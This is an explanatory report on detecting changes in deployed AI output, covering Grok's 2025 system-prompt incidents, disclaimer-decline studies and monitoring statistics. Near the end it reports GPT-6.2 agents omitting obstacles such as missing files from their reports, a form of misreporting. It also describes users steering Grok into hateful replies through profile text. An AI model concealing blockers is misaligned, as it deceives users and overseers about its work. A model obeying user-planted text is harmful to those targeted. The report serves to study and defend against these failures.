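xAI called the change an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. When users asked Grok about it, the bot produced an instruction to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes the text but warns that Grok may have made it up. xAI never published the altered prompt.

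The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that whoever made the unauthorized change had got around the existing review. The company also promised a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

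A monitor can test for such insertions by asking harmless questions about recipes, football results or software prices and checking whether unrelated subjects appear in the answers. It doesn't need a list of forbidden subjects, because an AI judge can flag anything off-topic, or a program can look for words that suddenly appear in answers to several unrelated questions, much as OpenAI's analysts counted mentions of goblins.

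Because the normal rate is close to zero, a simple alert rule works. Suppose the monitor asks one such question an hour and raises an alert when two of any eight consecutive answers mention the same unrelated subject. If a fault puts the subject into 30% of answers (an invented figure, since xAI gave none), the alert comes after about seven hours on average. If an unchanged system mentions the subject once in 1,000 answers, a false alarm occurs about once in 16 years.

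Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tried a more general test. They ask a model the same open questions about politics or religion on two occasions, then use a permutation test to compare the average embeddings of the two sets of answers. They ran the test on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had edited towards a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 pairs of samples in which the prompt differed and none of the 13 in which it was the same.

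All 37 pairs used the same edited prompt, so the result is weak evidence about other edits. A second experiment, on two OpenAI models and one Claude model, came closer to testing for a hidden bias. The edited prompts gave the model a belief in some conspiracy theory and asked it not to mention it. The questions were about politics in general and weren't designed around the theories, yet the test flagged 185 of 186 changes. Across all the experiments, it gave 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons. However, the test reacts to almost anything, and earlier work with the same method found that even typos in a prompt can set it off. It would probably have raised an alarm in May, but someone would still have had to read the answers to find out what had changed.

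### July: sixteen hours of hateful replies

The July fault began with an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update brought outdated instructions back into use and changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 pm the next day. In that time Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. In The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI says that the old code made the bot susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

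xAI had announced its monitoring team less than two months earlier. By its own account it saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so at least three more hours passed before it switched the bot off. That day the bot's account thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI to identify problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The company deleted posts, introduced a block on hate speech before Grok posts, removed the old code and published a new prompt.

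Polite test questions from a clean account might have found nothing wrong, because the bot matched the tone of the thread it was answering. The right measure is the share of real replies that contain hateful content. Unlike most real traffic, the bot's replies on X are public, so anyone with access to enough posts can sample them. By the usual formula, detecting a rise in the hateful share from 0.1% to 1% takes about 1,050 replies from before the change and as many from after it. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it takes about 3,000 from each period. At 500 replies an hour, the alert would come after about two hours in the first case and six in the second.

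A filter like the one xAI introduced complicates this measurement. If it blocks most hateful replies before they appear, their rate among public replies stays low even when the underlying system is faulty. The provider should therefore also track how many replies the filter blocks.

### How often to check

None of these tests helps if the monitor doesn't look while the fault is live. For a fault that lasts L hours and a check every D hours, starting at a random moment,

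average number of checks during the fault = L / D

chance of missing it entirely = 1 − L / D, or zero if L is at least D

A daily check misses a 16-hour fault one time in three (1 − 16/24), while an hourly check samples it 16 times. The last column uses six hours for May's "several hours".

| Time between checks | Checks during a 16-hour fault | Chance of missing it | Chance of missing a 6-hour fault |
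|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 1 or 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0 or 1 | 33% | 75% |
| 1 week | 0 or 1 | 90% | 96% |

A monitor that collects 24 answers in one daily batch will miss a 16-hour fault at least a third of the time, however good its test. If it instead collects one answer an hour, the two-in-eight rule catches about 95% of such faults, assuming 30% of answers are affected. Either schedule costs about $53 a year at the token price assumed earlier.

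Rules that require a change to persist are designed to filter out short faults like these. If a monitor samples once a day and requires a change to last four days, as in the border-input field test, a 16-hour fault can affect at most one of the samples needed. Averaging over a week also dilutes such faults, since an insertion in 30% of answers for 16 hours appears in under 3% of the week's answers.

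Even the hourly log probability test by Chauvin and colleagues, who cite the three Grok incidents as a reason for monitoring, would have had trouble detecting July's 16-hour fault. The test compares average log probabilities between windows of 24 responses, and the fault would have filled at most two thirds of a window. The average during the fault would have had to shift by at least 1.5 to move the whole window's average past their limit of 1.0. A second difficulty is that the test covered xAI's API, while the fault was in the code for the bot on X.

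Persistence rules are still needed, because a rule sensitive enough to react within hours to a vendor's fall from 50% to 40% of answers would go off constantly. A monitor should therefore run a fast rule for large changes in rare behavior and a slow rule for small changes in behavior that varies all the time. Both rules can use the same answers, though the monitor will then produce the false alarms of both.

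After a fast alert, the monitor should save the answers and immediately ask the question about 50 more times. The fault may be gone by the next day, as it was when TechCrunch tried again, and the saved answers would then be the only evidence.

### What a published prompt can show

Reading the system prompt is far quicker than inferring a change from hundreds of answers. In February, one person found the instruction and captured its exact wording in screenshots. No statistical test could have recovered that wording. If a provider publishes its prompts, a program can check them for changes every hour at almost no cost and send an alert for each new line.

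A monitor can also use a new line in a prompt to decide what to check. In the prompt it published after the July fault, xAI told Grok to search for sources representing all parties on controversial questions and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to The Decoder. Anyone tracking Grok's sources could have expected its citations of news sites to shift and checked whether they did.

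All this depends on the published prompt being the one in use. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI blamed the July fault on an instruction that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Those words appear nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. With manual updates, an employee who skips the review is unlikely to publish the change, so the repository shows authorised edits but misses unauthorised ones like the edit that caused the trouble in May.

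AI Futures Project argues that companies would rarely publish a false prompt on purpose, because regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly than silence, and whistleblower protection would make lying riskier still. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate fraud, but it does less about a repository that is merely out of date, which involves no lie and may go unnoticed. The group also concedes that a patient company could train a bias into the model, which publishing the prompt would not reveal. It therefore wants companies to publish the documents that set out their models' intended values as well.

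Asking the assistant for its prompt is a weak check. One user of Grok 4 Heavy got a refusal that Willison first took for secrecy but later thought might be a display bug. The model may also have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it.

The test that Kröger and Barkett used is a better check, because it was designed to tell whether a service uses a particular prompt. An auditor would run the same model with the published prompt through the API and compare its answers with those of the consumer product. This is difficult with Grok, because it also reads posts on X and xAI adds its own prefix to API requests. A match would be good evidence that the published prompt is in use, but a mismatch could have several innocent causes.

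### Whether the remedies held in 2026

By mid-2026 the published prompts may have been out of date. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text but gives the repository's last update as December 2025. Outsiders could not tell whether the prompt in use had also stayed the same since then. SiliconANGLE reported that the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August. Each new model gives readers more reason to check the file's date.

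xAI was still more open than most. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic also published system prompts. Its prompts cover Claude's website and apps but not the programming interface, and they leave out the descriptions of the tools that the model can use.

Little is known about the monitoring team. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI did not answer its survey, and there could be a team watching for bad posts that the index missed. Grok's offensive replies continued. In March 2026, Reuters relayed a Sky News report that X was investigating racist posts Grok had written in response to user prompts. In August, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users had got Grok to post offensive messages by exploiting the text in user profiles.

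Users provoked the replies in both cases, and neither report describes another unauthorised edit, so the stricter review may have worked. But in the August exploit, as in the July fault, text written by users steered the bot. A monitor for harmful content should therefore include test accounts with hostile profile text and replies in hostile threads, and repeat both tests after every update.

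## Detecting advice that disappears: medical disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

A reader or an AI judge could point to sponsored vendors and Grok's remarks about South Africa as added text that didn't belong, but a dropped warning leaves no text to point to. A monitor can flag off-topic subjects without a list of forbidden ones, but it can't flag everything an answer leaves out, because most of what is missing doesn't belong there. To detect an omission, the monitor needs a written list of what a sound answer to each question should contain.

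Suppose a user writes, "I've had a headache for three days and my neck is stiff. Which painkiller should I take?" An accurate comparison of ibuprofen and paracetamol can still be dangerous if it doesn't tell the user to get urgent care in case of fever or confusion, since these symptoms together can mean meningitis. A fact check would not catch this omission, just as it did not catch models leaving out a flight's price in the sponsorship experiments.

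### The disclaimer study of July 2025

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) is the best-known measurement of missing cautions. It tested 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek for medical disclaimers, using 500 patient questions. The questions came from common web searches and health sites, 100 in each of five categories, and a physician reviewed them. Models that can read images also received 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs, each with a plain question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Each item was submitted three times to each model through its programming interface.

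An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A program searched for such phrases, and people reviewed the results. Advice to see a doctor did not count, so the results don't measure how often answers included it.

| Models' release year | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
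|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (16.5%), GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%), Grok Beta (6%) | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, among them Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%), Claude 3 Opus (7.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5%) | 7.5% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%), GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (both 0%) | 0.97% |

Disclaimer rates varied widely with the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. Across all models, the rates were 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 12.6% for mental health, 5.2% for test results, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medicines and their interactions. Disclaimers were rarest for emergencies and medicines, where a wrong answer can do harm within hours.

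For images, Google's models kept their disclaimers longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in 26.9% of answers about mammograms and 68.8% of those about chest X-rays, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never did. Sharma and colleagues report that the average rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is inconsistent with the rates they give for the four models of that year, which average about 10%. The models added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer.

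### What four yearly averages can support

Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the yearly averages for medical questions and found that the disclaimer rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year (p = 0.028). There are only four yearly averages, and the one for 2022 comes from a single model. Without 2022, the fall is 5.7 percentage points a year. The fitted rate for 2025 is also slightly below zero, so the rate can't have kept falling steadily for much longer.

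Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for about 85% of the 2024 average if that year's nine models are weighted equally, as the models of 2023 and 2025 are. Without it, the average would be about 1.3%, and nearly all of the decline would come before 2024. The data show that most of the newer models rarely included a disclaimer, but they are weak evidence of how quickly the change happened.

The study also doesn't measure output drift, because Sharma and colleagues collected all the answers between 27 February and 12 April 2025. The years are the models' release dates, so the "2022" rate is GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate in spring 2025. Its answers may have been different in 2022, since Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes between two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

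The results for GPT-4o come closest to what a customer of one service might have noticed. The May 2024 version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. If an undated model name had switched from the May version to the August one, a customer using that name would have lost most of the disclaimers. About 95 answers from each period would have been enough to detect the drop.

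### Lost protection or discarded boilerplate

Sharma and colleagues think the decline leaves users less protected, because models make medical mistakes in a confident tone and a user who sees no disclaimer may take the answer for a doctor's advice. They recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the case is.

Another explanation is that developers removed a stock sentence as their models improved. The study offers some support for this, because models that diagnosed the images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers, so the correlation would appear even if accuracy had nothing to do with developers' decision to remove them. A sentence that appears in every answer also can't help a user tell a minor problem from an urgent one. Advice to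 get urgent care could protect the person with the stiff neck, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count such advice.

For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases, each in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the patient, and asked 41 models for recommendations. An AI judge found advice to consult a professional in 85% of the 35,055 answers and a statement that the model wasn't qualified in 11%. When the case was in a relative's or patient's voice, 95% of answers included the advice to consult a professional.

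The two rates often moved separately from one model to the next. These are the results for the patient's voice, with 285 answers per model:

| Developer | Older and newer model | "I'm not a doctor" | Advice to consult a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% → 0% | 94% → 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 31% → 1% | 98% → 93% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 → K3 | 27% → 1% | 99% → 95% |
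| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus → 3.7 Plus | 91% → 51% | 99% → 100% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 → 4.6 | 56% → 40% | 98% → 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 5 | 2% → 3% | 95% → 94% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 → Medium 3.5 | 2% → 1% | 96% → 76% |

Flathers and colleagues see no clear pattern across generations of models, and the pairs above are only a selection. But in five of the seven pairs, the disclaimer became rarer while the advice to consult someone stayed above 90%, which favours the boilerplate explanation. Specific warnings also remained common. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a class of sedatives) for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it was not a first choice.

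Mistral is the exception, because its newer model left out the useful advice in about a quarter of its answers to patients. A monitor that tracked only disclaimers would have shown no change. The audit covered only mental health and did not test emergencies or drug interactions, where Sharma and colleagues found few disclaimers. Neither study tested whether users behave more safely when they see either kind of caution.

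The two studies asked different questions and counted disclaimers differently, so their disclaimer rates can't be combined into one time series. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of mental health answers in the older study and in 12% of its answers to patients in the newer one. For the same reason, the 11% figure from 2026 isn't a recovery from the 0.97% figure from 2025.

### Building a checklist baseline

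A checklist turns "the advice got worse" into a set of prevalences that a monitor can test. For the headache question, it might have three items:

- The answer tells the user to get urgent care if there is fever, confusion or a rash.
- If the answer names a painkiller, it gives the maximum daily dose.
- It asks about other medicines or mentions interactions.

Clinicians should write the items independently and keep as requirements only those that nearly all of them listed. Flathers and colleagues set no answer key because experts in mental health often disagree about the right response. Monitoring requires less agreement than an answer key does, because it checks only for the minimum that a safe answer must contain. The monitor can still track disputed items without setting a pass mark for them.

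One of their results shows why some items will be disputed. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but in 18% of answers to patients. The models clearly had the information, since they recommended the drug to 79% of patients who asked about medication. Some psychiatrists would call leaving it out a serious omission, while others would call it a sensible way to send people to a prescriber first. Either way, the monitor needs a separate baseline for each kind of user.

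The items a judge checks for have to be narrow. To check their judge, Flathers and colleagues had two people label each of 200 answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement between the people was 0.79 on whether the answer said that the model wasn't a doctor, but only 0.39 on whether it recommended consulting a professional. The people marked this recommendation as present in 74% of answers, and the judge marked it in 85%. If people can't agree on what counts, a better judge won't help. "Tells the user to get care the same day if there is fever" leaves much less to interpretation than "recommends professional help".

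Even a long list will miss things. The four lists in the audit contained 343 treatments and tools but covered only 40% of what the models named. Much of the rest was drug classes, support organisations and laboratory tests. Flathers and colleagues log such names as candidates for the next version of the lists. A monitor can similarly have a model extract advice that recurs in the baseline answers, to add good advice that no expert thought to write down. Each version of the list needs a number, and a new item needs a baseline from stored answers before it can trigger an alert.

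The team's method for checking the judge is a good model for other teams. The human coders assessed each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. The team used 100 answers to improve the coding instructions, then compared the judge with the coders once, on another 200. To be accepted, the judge had to agree with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Refusals, hedges and silent omissions

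An answer can lack a clear warning for different reasons, which a yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish. The invented figures below show three ways the number of answers with an urgent-care warning could fall from 90 to 80 out of 100.

| | Baseline | More refusals | Vaguer wording | More silent omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hedge ("see someone if you're worried") | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
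| Refusal without a warning | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer without any warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The last change is the most dangerous because the user gets advice that looks complete. A user who is refused at least knows to ask elsewhere, although a good refusal would also include the warning. The monitor should therefore record both whether the model refused and whether its answer included the warning.

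Leaving refusals out of the calculation would hide the change in the second column. The warning would appear in 92% of the remaining answers before and 91% after, even though ten more users in every hundred got neither help nor a warning. Separate counts can also reduce the number of answers needed to detect a change. Detecting a fall in clear warnings from 90% to 80% takes 196 answers in each period, while detecting a rise in silent omissions from 4% to 14% takes 125.

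With ten items on the checklist and a threshold of 0.5% for each to limit false alarms, the 196 answers become 333.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

All these numbers assume perfect labels. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the answers that contain the warning (its sensitivity) and correctly finds no warning in 95% of those that don't (its specificity). When 90% of answers really contain the warning, it reports

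0.90 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 81.5%

and when 80% do, it reports

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 73%

The drop of 10 points appears as 8.5, and detecting it takes about 378 answers in each period instead of 196.

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges:

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

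This is the earlier formula for a judge's measured share, solved for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it. For the two periods it gives

(0.815 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.765 / 0.85 = 90%

(0.73 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.68 / 0.85 = 80%

Dividing by 0.85 corrects the estimated size of the drop but does not restore the lost statistical power. It enlarges the random error by the same factor as the difference, so the monitor still needs 378 answers.

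The denominator shows how much information the judge adds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55% has a denominator of 0.15. With this judge, the 10-point drop would appear as a drop of 1.5 points, and the monitor would need about 17,000 answers in each period to detect it. It would be better to rewrite the item or replace the judge.

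Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimated from a limited number of human labels, which widens the margin of error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by randomly redrawing these two rates, along with the data, 10,000 times. In the headache example, the 200 answers alone give the baseline a 95% margin of about 6 points. If people calibrated the judge by labelling 100 answers with the warning and 100 without it, the margin grows to about 9 points. Most answers contain the warning, so almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity, and extra labels should go to answers with the warning.

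A calibration error affects the estimated rate much more than the estimated change over time. If the judge's true sensitivity is 84% instead of 90%, the corrected baseline should be 97% instead of 90%, but the drop is still about 11 points. A rough calibration is therefore enough for a monitor that only has to detect drift, as long as the judge makes the same errors in both periods, because a constant bias cancels, as in Kaplan's test.

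New wording can break that condition, as with the more casual advice about the accountant. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% while the warning stays in 90% of answers, the judge detects it in 72.5% of answers, almost the same share as after a real loss. Correcting with the old sensitivity then gives almost the same result in both cases.

A person can tell whether the model is giving the warning less often or has only changed its wording by reading some of the answers in which the judge found no warning. If the share of answers with the warning has really fallen to 80%, about 70% of the answers the judge picked out will lack it. If only the wording has changed, about 35% will. Reading 20 of these answers, and treating the fall as real if at least 11 lack the warning, gives the right verdict about 95% of the time. This takes perhaps half an hour, and a monitoring procedure should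 require it before anyone reports that a model has stopped giving a safety warning.

### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 did not report

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools and then report what they did, can also leave out something the user needs to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, according to a passage of the card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so an overall score could easily have hidden the omissions.

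A user who is told that a sales report is finished won't suspect that the agent never found the March figures. The checklist item for this problem is unusually easy to write because a tester can create the obstacle. The tester deletes a file, assigns a task that needs it, and checks whether the agent's final message says the file was missing. Some runs should keep the file in place, because otherwise an agent that always reported a missing file would get a perfect score. If an update reduced the share of missing-file runs in which the agent reports the problem from 95% to 80%, testers could detect the drop with 73 such runs before the update and 73 after it.

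### Intended change or fault

Once a customer has confirmed that advice has disappeared, the easiest place to check whether the provider meant to remove it is the provider's documentation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI describes the model as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". GPT-6 Astra tended towards detailed, formatted answers. This difference would probably explain why a customer who switched from GPT-6 Astra to the newer model lost some caveats, though nothing in the description suggests that OpenAI wanted to remove urgent-care warnings.

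The other items on the checklist help test that explanation. If a general preference for brevity is the cause, answers should be shorter and several optional items should become rarer together. If answers are as long as before and only the warning is missing, the cause is more likely a new filter, a line in the system prompt or a fault. The spread of the change can also help distinguish a policy from a fault. A deliberate policy usually reaches every account covered by the release, although a gradual rollout reaches only some of them at first. Anthropic's routing error, in contrast, affected only some of the requests made on the same day.

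The customer can also add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Say when the user should get urgent care", and repeat the questions. If the warning appears as often as it used to, the model can still give it and only its default has changed. If the warning is still missing, something may be blocking it, and the customer should tell the provider. This test doesn't show whether the change was deliberate, because the added sentence would also restore a warning lost by accident.

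The failure to report obstacles is partly accidental and partly a result of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI clearly regards misleading reports as a defect. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 knowing that omissions had become more common in two tests, and added instructions to its coding agent Codex that substantially reduce them. Customers who build their own agents on these models would have to write such instructions themselves.

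A change the developer intended can still be unacceptable to people who rely on the advice. A developer may reasonably decide that most users prefer shorter answers, but a clinic that offers the same model to its patients needs the urgent-care warning. The clinic should restore the warning through its own system prompt and keep checking for it, because the next update may make that instruction less effective.
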